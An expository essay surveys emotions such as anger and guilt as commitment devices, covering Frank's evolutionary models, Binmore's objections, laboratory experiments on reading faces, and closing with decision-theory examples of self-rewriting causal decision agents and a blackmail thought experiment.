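Feelings also fade over time. A responder with *a* = 4 rejects $3 if she answers immediately, but accepts it if she has to wait until her anger has fallen to *a* = 1. A proposer who can delay her answer that long needs to offer only $2.50. The hitchhiker's guilt may also weaken on the drive into town. Fessler and Quintelier give the example of a suicide bomber who is driven by outrage and may falter at the last moment. A bomber who has already recorded a video announcing his plan is more reliable, because backing out would bring him and his family social ruin. Terrorist organisations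 try to combine both kinds of motive.

Anger cools, which gives an angry person time to learn that she has made a mistake. In the film, one deranged American officer orders the attack on the Soviet Union, but neither government can stop the machine once it has been triggered, whereas an angry leader might listen to an explanation.

New attacks can keep anger from cooling, though. Frank describes a feud of more than 35 years between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia. Either family could have stopped the violence by not avenging the latest attack, but each attack gave the other side a new reason for revenge.

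## Can committing emotions survive among people who fake them?

If blushing wins people trust and scowling wins them better offers, someone who feels neither guilt nor anger can gain by copying the signs. Frank compares this to mimicry among butterflies, and *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a Japanese review of his 1987 model, repeats the example. Monarch butterflies store poison, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. In the traditional account, the viceroy has almost the same pattern but no poison. Both species survive because the copy is imperfect and checking every butterfly would take predators a lot of effort.

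Frank asks whether honest people can likewise hold their own, in purely material terms, when cheats can copy the signs of honesty only imperfectly.

### Paying to inspect a partner

In the simplest version of Frank's model, people pair up for a single business venture, and nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. Honest people always cooperate and cheats never do. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

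| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| You cheat | 6 | 2 |

An honest person can inspect the others at a cost of 1 and be sure of finding an honest partner, which leaves her with 3. If she picks a partner at random, she can expect 4*h*, where *h* is the share of honest people in the population. She therefore inspects when 3 > 4*h*, that is, when *h* < 75%.

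Frank assumes that whichever type earns more becomes more common. When fewer than 75% of people are honest, honest people inspect others and deal only with each other. They get 3, while cheats are left to deal with each other and get 2, so honesty spreads. Above 75%, honest people stop inspecting. If 80% are honest, an honest person averages 3.2 and a cheat averages 5.2, so cheating spreads. The honest share therefore moves towards 75% from either side.

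When exactly 75% of people are honest, an honest person averages 3 whether she inspects or not. Cheats average 2 if all the honest people inspect and 5 if none do. If each honest person inspects two-thirds of the time, both types average 3, so neither type's share of the population grows.

With an inspection cost of *C*, the honest share of the population settles at 1 − *C*/4, which is 90% when *C* is 0.4 and 60% when it is 1.6. Frank therefore concludes in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short teaching summary, that the harder it is to judge character, the more cheats there will be. If *C* is more than 2, honest people who inspect earn less than cheats earn from each other, and honesty dies out.

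### Judging by imperfect signs

In Frank's fuller model, people judge each other's honesty from imperfect clues instead of detecting it with certainty. 鵜野 works through the model with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in place of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Everyone has a visible sign of honesty, which can be thought of as a score that depends partly on character and partly on chance. Honest people score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, and cheats score between 0 and 4, with an average of 2. Anyone who doubts a partner can choose a limited venture that requires no trust and has a payoff of 2.

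An honest person prefers the full venture if she thinks her partner is at least 50% likely to be honest. That likelihood depends on both the partner's score and how common honesty is. Someone who scores 3 has a 44% chance of being honest if 30% of the population is honest, and an 81% chance if 70% is.

Everyone wants a high-scoring partner, so people end up with partners whose scores match their own. A cheat who happens to score 3.9 will therefore probably find an honest partner to exploit.

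When almost everyone is a cheat, about 14% of honest people score above 4, which no cheat can do, so they can safely trust each other and get a payoff of 3. Everyone else plays safe and gets 2. Honest people therefore average 2.14, slightly more than the 2 that cheats get. When almost everyone is honest, honest people get 3, but cheats average about 3.7, because only 14% of them have scores low enough to identify them. Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so the honest share settles somewhere between these extremes.

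If reading a partner's score costs 0.25, the honest share settles higher, between 50% and 60%. In the simple model, a higher cost helped cheats because it encouraged honest people to stop checking. Here it mostly makes honest people choosier, because they need to be 62.5% confident in a partner before the full venture is worth the expense. Cheats with middling scores then lose their victims. Lowering the cost of checking character would therefore not necessarily reduce cheating.

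### How honesty gets started

The economist Joseph Harrington published a comment on Frank's model in 1989, and Frank published a reply. The model depends heavily on the assumption that some honest people show signs that no cheat can match. Without such signs, a few honest people in a population of cheats may have no way to find each other.

Suppose instead that the most honest-looking faces are ten times as common among honest people as among cheats. If 1% of the population is honest, a person with such a face is still only about 9% likely to be honest. With the payoffs in the table and a safe alternative worth 2, a partner has to be at least 50% likely to be honest to be worth the risk. People with the most honest-looking faces meet that threshold only if at least one person in eleven in the population is honest. Below that share, everyone plays safe, and honest people earn no more than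 cheats.

The simple model has a similar weakness, because it subtracts only 1 from an honest person's payoff for finding a partner, however rare honest people are. A more realistic model would subtract an amount for each person she inspects. Even at 0.1 per inspection, if 2% of people are honest, she would have to inspect 50 on average and lose 5 to find a partner worth 4. At that rate, searching beats the safe alternative only if more than 5% of people are honest.

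Honesty could still start in a family or small group where honest people are common, and spread from there. Frank's model therefore better explains how honest people could survive once established than how they could have appeared one at a time among cheats.

Another reason cheats may not take over, Collins suggests, is that people find them out and stop dealing with them. If so, Collins points out, a person's reputation matters more than the feelings his face shows.

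### Letting preferences evolve

Frank's honest people cooperate automatically. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a more general theory, which economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. In this theory, people do whatever they prefer, but their *material* payoffs determine which preferences spread. A preference that makes people give up money can spread if other people's reactions to it bring them more money than they give up.

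Suppose, using the payoffs in the table again, that some people feel guilt as bad as losing 5 whenever they cheat a partner who cooperates. This cheating is then worth only 1 to them, so they would rather cooperate and get 4. They still cheat partners who cheat. With probability *q*, two partners see each other's preferences, and otherwise neither does.

If almost everyone is prone to guilt, people cooperate unless they can see that their partner is guiltless, and they get about 4 on average. A guiltless newcomer gets 2 if his partner sees that he is guiltless, which happens with probability *q*, and 6 otherwise. His average is 6 − 4*q*, which is less than 4 only if *q* is above 1/2.

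| Chance of being seen (*q*) | Guiltless newcomer's average | Who does better? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | The guiltless newcomer |
| 0.2 | 5.2 | The guiltless newcomer |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | People prone to guilt |
| 1 | 2.0 | People prone to guilt |

Suppose instead that almost everyone is guiltless. A few guilt-prone people can protect themselves by cooperating only with those they recognise as guilt-prone. They get 2 from everyone else, as guiltless people do, and 4 when they recognise each other. They therefore do better on average than guiltless people for any *q* above zero, although the advantage is tiny while they are rare. This is more encouraging than the calculation about faces, because here guilt-prone people sometimes recognise each other with certainty.

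Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general results of this kind in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the population could not earn more on average by playing the game differently. When preferences are hidden, it must instead be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, meaning that nobody could earn more just by changing their own behaviour. People may still have unselfish feelings in that case, but overall they behave as though they cared only about material gain. Ely and Yilankaya had reached a similar conclusion about hidden preferences in 2001.

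These conclusions mostly still hold when preferences are almost always visible or almost always hidden, at least for outcomes in which people do not randomise. The main exception is that even a very small chance of preferences being seen can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium such as universal cheating, because the few guilt-prone people described above could begin to spread.

These results do not settle the problem of faking, because they take *q* as given. A guiltless person who learned to look guilt-prone would violate that assumption and earn 6 from each person he fooled. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, admit that someone who only seemed committed would have an advantage whenever people read each other imperfectly. They set the difficulty aside and argue that evolution must have solved it somehow, since people do turn down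 unfair offers and return money entrusted to them.

They also point out that honesty and anger can both improve the behaviour of an existing partner, but honesty also attracts new ones. People who can choose their partners look for honest ones, while someone dividing $10 would rather face a responder who accepts any offer than one who gets angry at a low one. An angry face is therefore most useful to people whom others cannot easily avoid.

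### Binmore's objection

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that Frank and Gauthier both make a mistake he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. In a review of Frank's *What Price the Moral High Ground?*, Binmore (2005) describes the fallacy as the belief that people can commit themselves to acts they will not want to carry out when the time comes, and can convince others that they are committed.

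Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, cites Darwin against the claim about convincing others. Darwin considered whether facial muscles beyond our control might reveal our intentions, but rejected the idea because people can learn to produce an expression by calling up the emotion that goes with it, as actors and confidence tricksters do. Binmore adds that any newspaper is full of reports of successful deceptions.

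The point about actors is a good one, though it gives more reason to doubt an honest face than an angry one. A trickster has to feel friendly only until his victim hands over the money. Someone who works himself into a rage to support a threat may still be enraged when the other person refuses, and may then carry out the threat.

*Emotions as Strategic Signals* (Ross and Dumouchel, 2004) objects to the claim about commitment on logical grounds. It argues that Frank's theory relies on Gauthier's constrained maximisers, and it endorses Binmore's earlier argument that no mathematically consistent game can contain such people. In modern game theory, a player's payoffs describe what she would choose, with all her feelings already included. If she would cooperate with a partner who cooperates, her payoff for doing so must be higher than for cheating him. But in a prisoner's dilemma, cheating always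 has the higher payoff. The idea of someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma because she is committed to it is therefore contradictory, and if a person seems to do this, the payoffs written down for her must leave something out.

This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted cooperation to be rational even when it goes against the agent's preferences. It is less serious for the version of Frank's theory in which guilt and anger change what people want. The two guilt-prone partners above face a prisoner's dilemma in money, but including their guilt in the payoffs makes it a different game.

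| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| You cheat | 6 − 5 = 1 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and to cheat if the other cheats, so to cooperate, each needs only assurance that the other will too. The game involves no constrained maximisers. Work on evolving preferences avoids the contradiction in the same way, by keeping material payoffs separate from what people want.

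### Emotions as conventional signals

Ross and Dumouchel accept that Frank has noticed something real, but they think he has misunderstood what emotions are. Frank treats an emotion as a state inside a person, which the face reveals. Ross and Dumouchel follow Daniel Dennett and other philosophers who locate the mind partly in its surroundings, and argue that emotions are social signals whose meaning comes from culturally evolved conventions. On their view, what is inside a person doesn't by itself make his state anger, just as the paper a $10 bill is printed on doesn't by itself make it worth $10.

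On Ross and Dumouchel's account, emotional signals help people settle which game they are playing. Two people starting a business might treat it as a strict contract and watch each other, or as a venture between friends. If one is warm and the other responds warmly, they have settled on the venture between friends. Ross and Dumouchel conclude that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination* (2001) develops the related view that emotional signals are especially useful in bargaining for conveying how strongly people want things. If two heirs are dividing furniture and one is visibly upset at losing a clock, the other can let her have it and ask for the table.

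But a conventional signal should be easier to fake than a blush. The heir might pretend to be upset about the clock to get the table as well. Conventions work best among people with no reason to mislead each other. Guilt-prone partners have no such reason, because someone who would feel terrible about cheating a trusting partner has nothing to gain by falsely winning his trust. But a person who feels no guilt could benefit from the deception, and he can learn the same convention.

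Frank defended his view in the same issue of the journal with *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*, and Ross and Dumouchel responded in *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004). If sincerity means having the right feeling, an observer can try to detect it in a stranger's face, but if it only means acting consistently with the signals one gives, a stranger has not yet done anything that could show it.

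If Ross and Dumouchel are right, emotions can still change how people treat each other, and people who would rather cooperate than exploit can still use them to recognize each other. But the theory no longer explains how these cooperators keep out people who feel no guilt. A hitchhiker who would feel guilty about not paying could tell the driver so through conventional signs, but a hitchhiker who would feel nothing could use the same signs. The driver would need other evidence, such as how the hitchhiker had treated people before.

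### Norms from repeated dealings

Binmore explains much of the same behaviour without assuming that people have any special ability to detect character. People mostly deal with neighbours and colleagues who will meet them again and can punish them for cheating. They learn norms that work in those dealings and follow them with strangers too. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a one-off game about contributing to a common fund among the Orma, an East African people, her assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the village collections that pay for schools. The players gave generously, although the game, unlike the real collections, had no penalty for giving nothing.

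Binmore offers a similar explanation for why people keep rejecting low offers in the ultimatum game. If nearly everyone follows a norm of offering $4 out of $10, a responder who would reject $1 almost never has to, so she loses very little by being stubborn and has little pressure to change. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that this is enough. They argue that if such dispositions are genetic and selection is reasonably strong, mutation would have to be implausibly frequent to keep offers as high as those people actually make. They add that people who reject an offer know they are losing money and do it to get even.

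Even Binmore leaves some room for sincere feeling. He cites a model by Jakub Steiner in which players are only slightly angry with people who contribute nothing to a common fund. They punish only the worst offender and share the cost, so a little anger from each is enough. Because nobody wants to be the worst offender, everyone contributes.

Binmore also describes a model labour market in which pretenders do most of what sincere people do. Eight employers and nine workers meet anonymously over many rounds. Employers choose whether to pay well, and well-paid workers choose whether to work hard. Each person has a one-in-eight chance of being a committed reciprocator, who plays fair until he sees someone break the pattern and then never plays fair again. The others care only about their own payoffs. In one equilibrium, the selfish players imitate the reciprocators, so all the employers pay well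 and all the workers work hard until the final round, when the selfish workers shirk. A hitchhiker who will never see the driver again is already in his final round when he gets into the car, so if he were pretending in this way, he would not pay the driver.

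## What do experiments show about emotions and credibility?

If anger and guilt work as commitments, their signs should help others predict what a person will do, others should act on those signs, and the feelings should lead people to accept a loss. Psychologists and economists have tested all three predictions, mostly with students playing games for small sums of money.

### Can strangers predict each other's choices?

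In 1993 Frank tested his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and told them that they would soon play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each other. Exploiting a partner paid $3, mutual cooperation $2, mutual defection $1 and being exploited nothing. The groups talked for half an hour and could make any promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each person then chose whether to cooperate or defect and predicted what the other two would do. Their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

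*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combines this result with later experiments by Jeannette Brosig and by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues, and with three new experiments.

| Experiment | People | Minutes of talk | Group size | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 30 | 3 | Above chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 10 | 2 | 2.58 |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 10 | 2 | Above chance |
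| First new experiment | 60 | 25 | 3 or 4 | 0.90 |
| Second new experiment | 84 | 30 | 3 | 2.19 |
| Third new experiment | 158 | 10 to 20 | 2 or 3 | 4.00 |

The odds ratio is the odds that people forecast cooperation from someone who cooperated, divided by the odds that they forecast it from someone who defected. A ratio of 1 means the forecasts carry no information. The first new experiment therefore failed to replicate the original result. Across all six experiments, the ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

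If half of all people cooperate and forecasters are equally good at identifying cooperators and defectors, a ratio of 2.19 means the forecasters are right about 60% of the time. That accuracy would be more than enough in Newcomb's problem, and enough to make honesty worthwhile for a hitchhiker who badly needs the lift. But it is well below the 75% that Gauthier's cooperators needed in the earlier example where they made up half the population.

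The forecasters may not have been reading emotions. Everyone knew about the game while they talked, so a listener could rely on what people promised. The analysis leaves out people who said they would defect, because their partners always believed them. Two people who got on well might also both cooperate and both expect cooperation without judging each other's character. And students who have just spent half an hour together may expect to meet again on campus, which gives them an ordinary reason to behave well.

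In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, then play a game they had not been told about, so they could not make promises beforehand. Players cooperated in 66% of their decisions, but their partners could not tell who would cooperate. Crossing one's arms, leaning back, and touching one's face or hands, which an earlier experiment had linked to selfish play, did not predict how people played. Other students watched the conversations on video. Those who did not yet know about the game came closest to beating chance, but they clearly beat it only when judging the opposite sex. That result may be luck, given how many comparisons the study made.

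The players' behaviour also suggests that they had no simple honest or dishonest disposition to detect, because their choices depended partly on who their partner was. They cooperated more with attractive partners, and those who scored higher on a test of psychopathic traits were less likely to cooperate with people who had interrupted them.

Photographs appear to be even less helpful. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) paid students for judging strangers well from their faces alone. In one study 131 students decided whom to trust, and in another 266 predicted who would prove trustworthy. The researchers found no relation between these judgements and how the strangers had behaved.

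These failures count less against Frank's theory than they might seem to, because a person who would feel guilty about cheating has no reason to show it while chatting about her degree course or posing for a photograph. The theory predicts that the signs will appear when she makes a promise, and the experiments with announced games come closer to that situation.

Reed and colleagues looked for such signs by filming people as they discussed what they would do in the game. They coded polite smiles separately from smiles of real pleasure, which people cannot easily produce at will. Reed and DeScioli report that people who smiled more, with either kind of smile, were more likely to cooperate. This weakens the idea that a smile is informative because it is hard to fake.

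### Can a face reveal who will reject a low offer?

Anger is harder to test than honesty, because others have to be able to tell, before anyone provokes a person, that she would get angry. In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) studied this with an ultimatum game over €9. At a laboratory in Tilburg, 131 proposers could each offer a responder either €5 or €2. All 62 responders offered €5 accepted, while 20 of the 69 offered €2 rejected it.

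Before the responders knew anything about the game, the researchers photographed them with neutral expressions and filmed them reading out instructions for changing a printer cartridge and acting out anger and other emotions. Observers in Amsterdam then saw pairs of responders, one who had rejected €2 and one who had accepted it, and earned money for picking out the rejecter. They were right 54.8% of the time with photographs. They were right 51.7% of the time with videos, which is not reliably better than guessing. The abstract of the version published in 2018, also called *Predictably Angry*, reports that observers did 10% better than random guessing, which again means about 55% correct.

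The most useful clue was that rejecters tended to have less symmetrical faces. An observer who always picked the less symmetrical of the two faces as the rejecter would have been right 69% of the time. But asymmetry is not an emotional display, and a responder cannot show more of it when she wants to be taken seriously.

The acted anger is more relevant to faking. According to face-reading software, responders who went on to accept €2 looked practically as angry while pretending as those who rejected it. However, there were only about 20 rejecters, and the responders were posing for a camera and had no reason to try hard.

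### Does an angry face get better offers?

Reed, DeScioli and Pinker's *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which an angry face raised offers after a demand for 70% of the money but not after a demand for half. According to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* (2014), 870 people took part online, with $1 to divide. Before making an offer, each proposer read the responder's demand and watched a clip of her looking angry or neutral.

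If the scowl had worked by frightening proposers or making them want to placate the responder, it would probably have raised offers after either demand. The researchers explain the difference by what proposers already believed. Responders often reject offers of less than half, so a threat to do so is credible even from someone who looks calm. But a threat to reject 50 or 60 cents because she wanted 70 is hard to believe, so an angry face could make it more convincing.

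This contrast favours credibility over intimidation, but not decisively. A frightened proposer has no reason to offer more than the responder demands, so if most proposers were already offering half to the calm woman who demanded half, fear could not have raised their offers much either.

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) defend a version of the intimidation account. They agree that the anger face is a signal, but argue that evolution shaped its particular muscle movements to make a person look stronger. A stranger in an online clip cannot hit anyone, so strength should not matter in this game. However, people may still yield to a strong-looking face out of habit.

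Proposers also offered more after the angry clip when the experimenters told them that it came from a "typical responder" rather than their own partner. This result fits either account, since proposers may have inferred that their partner would be just as stubborn, or the scowl may have put them in a more yielding mood.

The same actress played the responder in all the clips, posing her expressions and never having to accept or reject anything. In the article, which the Association for Psychological Science wrote and PsyPost republished, Reed says that the team was surprised to find an effect when the anger was "literally faked". The experiment therefore shows that people believe angry threats, but it cannot show that they are right to. The abstract of the original paper nevertheless concludes that angry expressions are "honest signals". Supporting that claim would require real responders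 who sometimes carry out their threats.

van Leeuwen and colleagues describe another ultimatum experiment, by Jaschke and colleagues (2013), in which proposers saw photographs of responders who had really stated the lowest offer they would take. Proposers offered more to people who looked trustworthy, although looking trustworthy had nothing to do with what those people would accept. Responders who looked dominant were actually willing to accept *less* than others, and proposers did not pick up on it.

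### Do smiles and other expressions win cooperation?

Smiles have a less consistent effect on the people who see them. In the experiment by Reed and colleagues, people who received more smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. Reed and DeScioli suggest that these people may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to exploit a cooperator. The second explanation is possible because, in a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner has no reason to cooperate even when convinced of one's good intentions. The hitchhiker is in a better position, because the driver gains by giving him the lift if she believes him.

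How a person smiles may matter more than how much. Danvers and Shiota's *Dynamically engaged smiling predicts cooperation above and beyond average smiling levels* (2018) analysed conversations between 123 pairs of strangers who then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. People were more likely to cooperate with a partner whose smiles responded to their own. Danvers and Shiota propose that smiling responsively takes attention, which would make it a more reliable sign than a fixed grin. But a swindler who listens carefully could presumably smile responsively too. The timing of a smile can also be manipulated, at least on a screen. Krumhuber et al. (2007) adjusted an animated face so that its smiles appeared and faded slowly or quickly, and found that people judged the slow smiles more genuine.

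Most of these experiments involve posed faces or a single meeting. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026), pairs instead played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 30 rounds while software read their expressions through a webcam. In one condition, players saw a simple cartoon face that showed their partner's strongest emotion if it passed an intensity threshold. In the other condition, they saw no face.

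Seeing the cartoon face multiplied the odds of cooperation by about 1.6. It made no significant difference after the other player had cooperated. After either player defected, however, players who could see the face were more likely to cooperate in the next round. Oudah and Wooders interpret this as forgiveness, since a sad face after a defection may suggest that the defector regrets it.

This benefit differs from the deterrence Frank described, since these players seem to have retaliated less when they could see each other. When a partner defected, the software mainly detected contempt and sadness. It is also unclear how much the emotions mattered, because players in the comparison condition saw no face at all, and Sparks and colleagues mention research in which even pictures of eyes made people more cooperative. Past play predicted a player's choices better than any expression did, which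 supports Binmore's view that people who meet repeatedly have less need to read faces.

### Does a reputation for madness help leaders?

Outside the laboratory, some leaders have tried to gain from seeming too angry to control. In *Emotions*, Collins quotes Richard Nixon explaining what he called the Madman Theory to an aide during the Vietnam War. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism and had his hand on the nuclear button, and that "We can't restrain him when he's angry". He expected them to beg for peace within days.

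In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping Soviet leaders would notice and press North Vietnam to compromise. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). Nixon did not get the concessions he wanted, and American forces stayed in the war until 1973.

A single failure proves little, but broader evidence is not encouraging either. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus compared leaders with and without a reputation for madness. Leaders with the reputation were generally worse at deterring challenges, and it helped them in crises only under certain conditions. The comparison is not an experiment, and leaders may come to seem mad because they are already in dangerous disputes.

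Such a reputation could also backfire, because a threat works only if the other side believes that giving in will keep it safe. A responder who is furious about a low offer will calm down if she gets a better one, but a leader who seems capable of anything might attack even a country that has done what he asked, so his rivals may prefer to arm themselves or strike first. Anger works better as a commitment when others can see what would provoke it and what would end it.

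### Does anger make people reject low offers?

Even a visible and convincing emotion would not commit anyone to a costly act if it accompanied the act without causing it. Responders might reject €2 because they follow a norm of fairness, and their anger might play no part in the decision.

van Leeuwen and colleagues tried to measure the anger directly by filming 57 of their responders during the game. The software got usable readings from 25 people who had just received the low offer, of whom six rejected it. The rejecters looked angrier on average, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

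To get a larger sample, the researchers estimated the anger of the other 44 responders from their facial asymmetry, which was correlated with anger among the 25. With these estimates included, rejecters were significantly angrier than accepters. But the researchers had also found that people with asymmetrical faces reject more often, so estimating anger from asymmetry would tend to make rejecters look angrier whether or not they were. The same problem affects their finding, based on seven rejecters, that observers did better, at about 61% with photographs, when the rejecter was among the angriest.

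Better evidence that feelings matter comes from a study by Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), which van Leeuwen and colleagues describe. Responders who rejected a low offer lost their own share, but the proposer still kept his. People rejected low offers anyway. They could not have been trying to punish the proposer financially, since he lost nothing, or to make the outcome more equal, since rejecting made it less equal. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed the rejections to anger, though pride would also explain them. Other researchers have found that people have sweatier skin and more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when they reject unfair offers, but these correlations do not show what caused the rejections.

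If anger drives rejection, people should reject more when they face an insulting offer than when they state in advance what they would accept. Earlier research found this pattern, but the Tilburg data differ. After the main game, responders stated the minimum they would accept in a second game with a new partner. Among the 62 who had just received €5, 28 (45%) said they would reject €2, whereas only 29% of those who actually faced a €2 offer had rejected it. These 62 may have come to expect €5 and so resented €2 more, as the theory of frustration described earlier would predict. It may also be easier to say you would reject an offer that nobody has made yet.

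### Does guilt make people keep promises?

In a trust game run by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), people who made promises behaved more reliably, and their partners expected them to. This is consistent with Battigalli and Dufwenberg's model, in which people feel guilty in proportion to how far they let someone down.

Christoph Vanberg (2008) separated the promise from the expectation by giving some players a new partner after the promises had been made. The new partner had received a promise from somebody else, and so expected just as much as the old one. Players treated the new partner less well, so it seems that people care about keeping their own word and not only about avoiding disappointing others. Guilt might still explain this, if people feel guilty about breaking a promise rather than about the disappointment it causes. For the hitchhiker, this would mean that saying "I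 will pay you" binds him more than knowing that the driver is counting on the money.

Studies that measured people's feelings offer similar but inconclusive evidence. Oudah and Wooders found that players who defected while their partners could see a face showed less joy and more negative emotion, whereas defectors in the faceless condition showed no significant change. The first group was also more likely to cooperate in the next round. That looks like guilt, but these players may also have worried about revenge, since they had many more rounds to play with the same partner. *Predictable and Predictive Emotions* (Schniter and Sheremeta, 2014) likewise links the emotions people report after a breach of trust to later apologies and renewed trust. None of these experiments varies guilt while holding everything else constant, so they can't show that guilt itself causes the behavior.

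### The weakest link

People clearly respond to angry faces, and there is reasonable, if indirect, evidence that feelings affect costly choices. The least secure part of the theory is that others can tell from a person's display of anger what that person will do.

The Tilburg game shows how much better the signal would have to be. A proposer who offered €5 was sure of keeping €4. One who offered €2 kept €7 unless the responder rejected the offer. Responders did so 29% of the time, so the low offer earned the proposer about €4.97 on average. A proposer who cares only about money should offer €5 only if he thinks the chance that a €2 offer will be rejected is above 3/7, or about 43%.

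Suppose that every responder looks either angry or calm, and that this impression is right 54.8% of the time, which was the observers' accuracy with photographs. An angry-looking responder then has about a 33% chance of rejecting €2. The proposer should still offer her €2, and she will lose money whenever she rejects it out of anger. Looking angry would earn her a better offer only if the impression were right at least about 65% of the time.

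A genuinely angry face might be that informative, but the experiments have not tested this. Observers in Amsterdam judged people who had not yet been provoked, and proposers online responded to an actress. In a direct test, real responders would film their own threats, knowing that a convincing one could earn them more money. Researchers would then check whether the responders who looked angriest were the ones who rejected the low offer.

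## What would a causal decision maker turn itself into?

People only partly control their anger and guilt, and strangers read both poorly. A computer program that could rewrite its own decision procedure would not need emotions to commit itself, and anyone with its code could check the new procedure. If the program followed CDT, it would often have good reason to switch to a different procedure. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work out which procedure it would adopt and argue that this procedure would still have a serious weakness.

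### Before and after copying

Suppose a CDT agent will play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Soares and Fallenstein give the agent two chances to rewrite itself, one before the copying and one after.

| Time | What happens | What a CDT agent does |
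|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Rewrites itself to cooperate |
| 2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| 3 | Each of the two may rewrite itself | Changes nothing, if it missed its chance at time 1 |
| 4 | The two play | Cooperates if it rewrote itself at time 1, and otherwise defects |

At time 1 the agent's choice affects both players, because the copy will inherit whatever code the agent has. If the agent keeps following CDT, both will defect and it will get a payoff of 1, but if it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. An agent following CDT would therefore rewrite itself to cooperate, which means it would stop following CDT.

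At time 3 the two are still identical, but neither can affect the other. Let *p* be the probability that the other one cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2*p*, while defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Rewriting itself to cooperate would lower the agent's payoff by 1 whatever *p* is, so it declines. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperating with a psychological twin is auspicious but not efficacious.

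The agent wants the same things at both times, but it can affect what the copy will do only at time 1. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in what CDT aims at, and an agent that foresees the drift will accept some loss to prevent it.

The rewrite at time 1 does not make the agent cooperative in general. If the agent cared only about the original's winnings, and each player could tell whether it was the copy, the agent would do better to write "cooperate if you are the copy, and defect if you are the original", because the original would then get 3.

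### Old predictions and new ones

More generally, at any time *t*, a CDT agent should adopt the policy that has the best causal consequences as of *t* and follow it from then on. Decision theorists often call the result Son-of-CDT, or the successor of CDT. It takes account of others' predictions only when they are based on its state after *t*, because the rewrite can't influence predictions based on its earlier state.

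Yudkowsky's example is an agent that rewrites itself at 7:00 p.m. Suppose one predictor reads its code at 6:59 and another at 7:01, and each sets out Newcomb's boxes at 9:00. The rewritten agent takes both boxes from the first predictor and gets $1,000, but takes only one box from the second and gets $1,000,000.

The first predictor leaves its box empty, because anyone who can read the code at 6:59 can work out what the agent will do at 7:00. If the agent were about to become a one-boxer towards everybody, this predictor would foresee it and fill the box. But at 7:00 a CDT agent reasons that the predictor has already read its code, that nothing it writes now will change the prediction, and that taking one box from this predictor would only lose it $1,000. It therefore writes an exception for anyone who read the old code, which the predictor foresaw at 6:59.

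The source of the predictor's information matters here, not when the predictor acts. Both predictors fill their boxes after the agent rewrites itself, but only one has seen the results. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) builds a formal model with a separate variable for the agent's decision theory. In that model, changing the theory helps in Newcomb's problem only if the change causally affects the prediction.

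Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, sets a similar cutoff for human players at the point where the predictor has gathered its information, so the cutoff changes with each problem. The successor's cutoff stays at the moment of the rewrite. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents the successor builds will keep that same cutoff, so an agent built at midnight would still check whether a predictor's knowledge came from before or after 7:00.

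In practice, the successor may not know whether a predictor read its old code or its new code. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and at 7:00 the agent assigns probability *s* to the predictor using the new code. Always taking one box then raises the agent's expected winnings by 1,000,000*s* dollars and costs it $1,000, so the rule is worth adopting if *s* is above 0.1%. The successor would take both boxes only when it was almost certain the predictor had relied on old information.

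### Blackmail with the original code

The exception would hardly matter if few predictors had old information, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that anyone with a copy of the agent's original code can deliberately exploit the exception.

Their victim is a rich artificial agent that trades on the stock market. The blackmailer is a researcher who is known to be honest and who predicts such agents perfectly when he has their code. He has written a virus that will cause a market crash, costing him and the agent $150 million each. After he releases it, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He hates risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. (Even a blackmailer who didn't mind risk would have to be more than 60% sure, since he stands to gain $100 million or lose $150 million.)

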